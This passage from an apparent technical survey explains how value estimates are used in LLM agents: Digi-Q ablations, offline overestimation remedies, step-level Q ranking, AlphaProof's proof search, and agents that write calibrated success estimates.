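The second row is unusually direct evidence for bootstrapping, which added about 20 points. Bai and colleagues attribute this gain to avoiding the noise in full returns. The critic in VC-PPO worked well when it learned from full returns, but VC-PPO could average out the noise over a steady supply of new answers, while Digi-Q had only a small fixed log.

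The fourth row gives evidence about what pretraining provides. Without the first stage, the Q-function could not reliably distinguish similar actions, such as taps at different positions on the screen. State values were much easier to learn, and features from the model's untuned image encoder were enough to learn them. So the pretrained features seem to have contained information about how promising a screen was, but too little about what each tap would do. Luo and colleagues read action values from untuned language models with a linear probe, but their grid had only four possible moves and the prompt described it in text.

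The last comparison is less controlled because the policy gradient and weighted imitation versions learned only from the logged action on each screen, while the full method chose from 16 candidates. Still, the same value estimates led to a success rate of 58% or 19% depending on how the policy used them, so an agent that performs poorly doesn't necessarily have poor value estimates.

### Overestimating unseen actions

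An action-value model estimates a value for any action, including actions missing from its training log. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Q-learning passes this estimate back to earlier states, and a policy trained on these estimates will prefer the overrated action. An agent that could act would try the action, receive no reward and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns only from a log never gets this correction.

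Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer on a fixed log of Twenty Questions dialogues, and its score depended on how the policy learned. With an unrestricted policy gradient, ArCHer averaged −20, the lowest possible score. When the policy instead imitated logged utterances in proportion to their estimated advantage, ArCHer averaged −14.1. That was better than plain imitation, which averaged −16.8, and imitation of the best dialogues, which averaged −15.4.

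The usual remedies all keep the agent's actions close to those in its log. ILQL adds a loss term that lowers Q for tokens other than the logged one. ILQL and ArCHer also train two Q estimates and use the lower one. In Q-SFT, the lower limit on p falls as an action gets rarer, so two tokens that are both worth 0.5 could have estimates as low as 0.2 and 0.02 if they make up 40% and 4% of the log. Digi-Q compares only candidates generated by the imitation policy.

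A policy that stays too close to the one that produced the log can't improve on it. Bai and colleagues measured this distance as KL divergence. Digi-Q, the best agent, had moved 3.28, only slightly further than the weighted imitation policy, which had moved the least at 2.84. The policy gradient version had moved 7.15. They also warn that their critic would need to be more robust if the agent kept learning from its own attempts, because its actions would drift away from those in the log.

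### Ranking candidates and sampling more

Developers can't always retrain an agent, especially if they can access it only through a company's API. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) left the agent unchanged and trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model to rank its proposed actions.

To collect data, an agent explored a tree of possible actions and played each new branch to the end. Each action's estimated Q was the average final reward below it in the tree, without bootstrapping. At each step along the best path, the researchers paired the action taken with the alternative that had the lowest Q. They then trained the small model on these pairs with DPO and used its log ratio as the action's score. When the agent acts, it proposes several actions and takes the one with the highest score.

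Adding a learned action-value model raised the performance of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, by 103% on WebShop and 75% on questions that require several look-ups. The same value model also helped other agents, so developers can collect its training data with a cheap agent and then use it with a more capable one.

The headline gains come from comparing agents with and without the whole procedure, so they don't show how much a learned value improves on a simpler way of choosing, such as taking the most common proposal. Extra samples alone would not be enough, because the agent still needs some way to choose among them. If each proposed action has a 30% chance of being good and the chances are independent, five proposals will include a good one 83% of the time, but an agent that picks among them at random will still choose well only 30% of the time.

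In Xu and colleagues' search on maths problems, choosing reasoning steps by a value signal worked better than choosing them at random. Digi-Q, which samples candidate actions only during training, improved steadily as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16. Copying a random candidate would just reproduce the imitation policy, so Digi-Q's Q estimates must account for most of that improvement.

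Ranking also takes a lot of computation. CHAI ran about four times as long as ArCHer because it had to generate five utterances for each choice. ILQL avoids generating multiple candidates by changing token probabilities directly, but it uses three transformers in training and two when it acts, and it takes twice as long to train as imitation learning. Digi-Q runs its Q-function only during training.

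Bai and colleagues also compared critics at equal training compute, measuring accuracy against human judgements of 483 logged states. A small network on tuned, frozen features was much more accurate than a 3-billion-parameter model whose weights were all trained by TD. Extra compute eventually made the larger model less accurate. These results are a good reason to freeze the features, but they don't measure how well agents act. To compare agents fairly, researchers would have to count the resources used to collect data and train the value model, then give the plain agent the same amount for extra attempts or further training.

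### Values in a search for proofs

An agent that can undo its actions can use values to decide where to search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The state lists what the proof has established and what remains to be shown. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

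In AlphaProof, each tactic earns −1, so the return is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits the problem into parts, the return counts only the longest part. For two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, the return is −7, not −10. AlphaProof's value output therefore estimates the length of the longest remaining branch of the proof.

The system's transformer has 3 billion parameters and learned first from code and mathematical text, then from human proofs. It proposes tactics and estimates the value of the current state. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, gets values for the resulting states and puts more effort into the promising states. The program needs only one working tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic creates several new goals, the program must prove all of them. The search results train both the proposals and the value estimates. An overestimated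 value can waste search time, but Lean would still reject an invalid proof.

Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours of processor time per problem raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two sets of competition problems. But extra search did not make up for a weaker network. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, and earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more simulations. This suggests that sampling alone is not enough, but it does not show how much the value output contributed, because training also improved the proposed tactics.

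Learning also helped after search had stalled. When Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof further on variations of each hard problem, its success rate rose by another 15 percentage points. The extra training took far more computation than the 12-hour search, up to hundreds of processor-days per problem, so the two methods were not compared at equal compute.

### Estimates that the agent writes out

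Language models can also express values in text. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) asked models which of two situations showed more progress, then used the answers to reward a separate agent. In a small grid world, the reward identified picking up a key and opening a door as important steps towards the goal. In three environments, the models' preferences agreed more closely with the agent's own value function as the agent improved.

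GPT-4o did poorly in most of the tested environments when it chose the actions itself. This resembles the gap that Luo and colleagues found between values and choices. But other models made the judgements, so the result does not show that a single model could judge situations well and still act badly in them.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to write its own estimates. Before each action, the agent describes what it expects to happen and gives its chance of success if it follows the plan, such as 85%. It first learns from examples by a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, which wrote the forecasts and guessed the percentages after seeing how a successful attempt continued. Reinforcement learning then corrects the estimates. If q is the written chance and I is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the agent's estimate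 earns

I − (q − I)²

An estimate of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.33 if it always writes 0.9 and 0.24 if it always writes 0.6. The agent therefore minimizes its average loss by writing its true success rate. The estimates also affect how the actions are trained, because an action gets extra credit when the estimate at that step is higher than in other attempts at the same problem.

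| Agent | Average on search questions | Average on competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, no success estimates | 48.7 | 27.7 |
| Forecasts and estimates, standard GRPO | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| Estimates corrected and used for credit | 50.6 | 29.5 |

Writing the estimates made little difference by itself. Correcting them and using them for extra credit helped more, but the last agent also earned a reward when its forecasts mentioned things that later happened. Without that reward, it scored 50.1 on search questions, so the correction and the extra credit together added about one point. The experiment does not separate their effects.

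To forecast well, the agent also needed forecasts in its large-scale training. When Zhang and colleagues introduced them only in fine-tuning, the agent learned the format but often wrote vague plans. In one example, it gave such a plan a 100% chance of success.

The agent writes its percentage estimate before it chooses the action, so the extra credit reflects how promising the plan looked, even if the action departs from that plan. It is unclear whether the agent uses the estimate when it acts. Researchers could test this by changing a written 85% to 20% just before the agent chooses. If the agent uses its estimates, it should then reconsider the plan more often.
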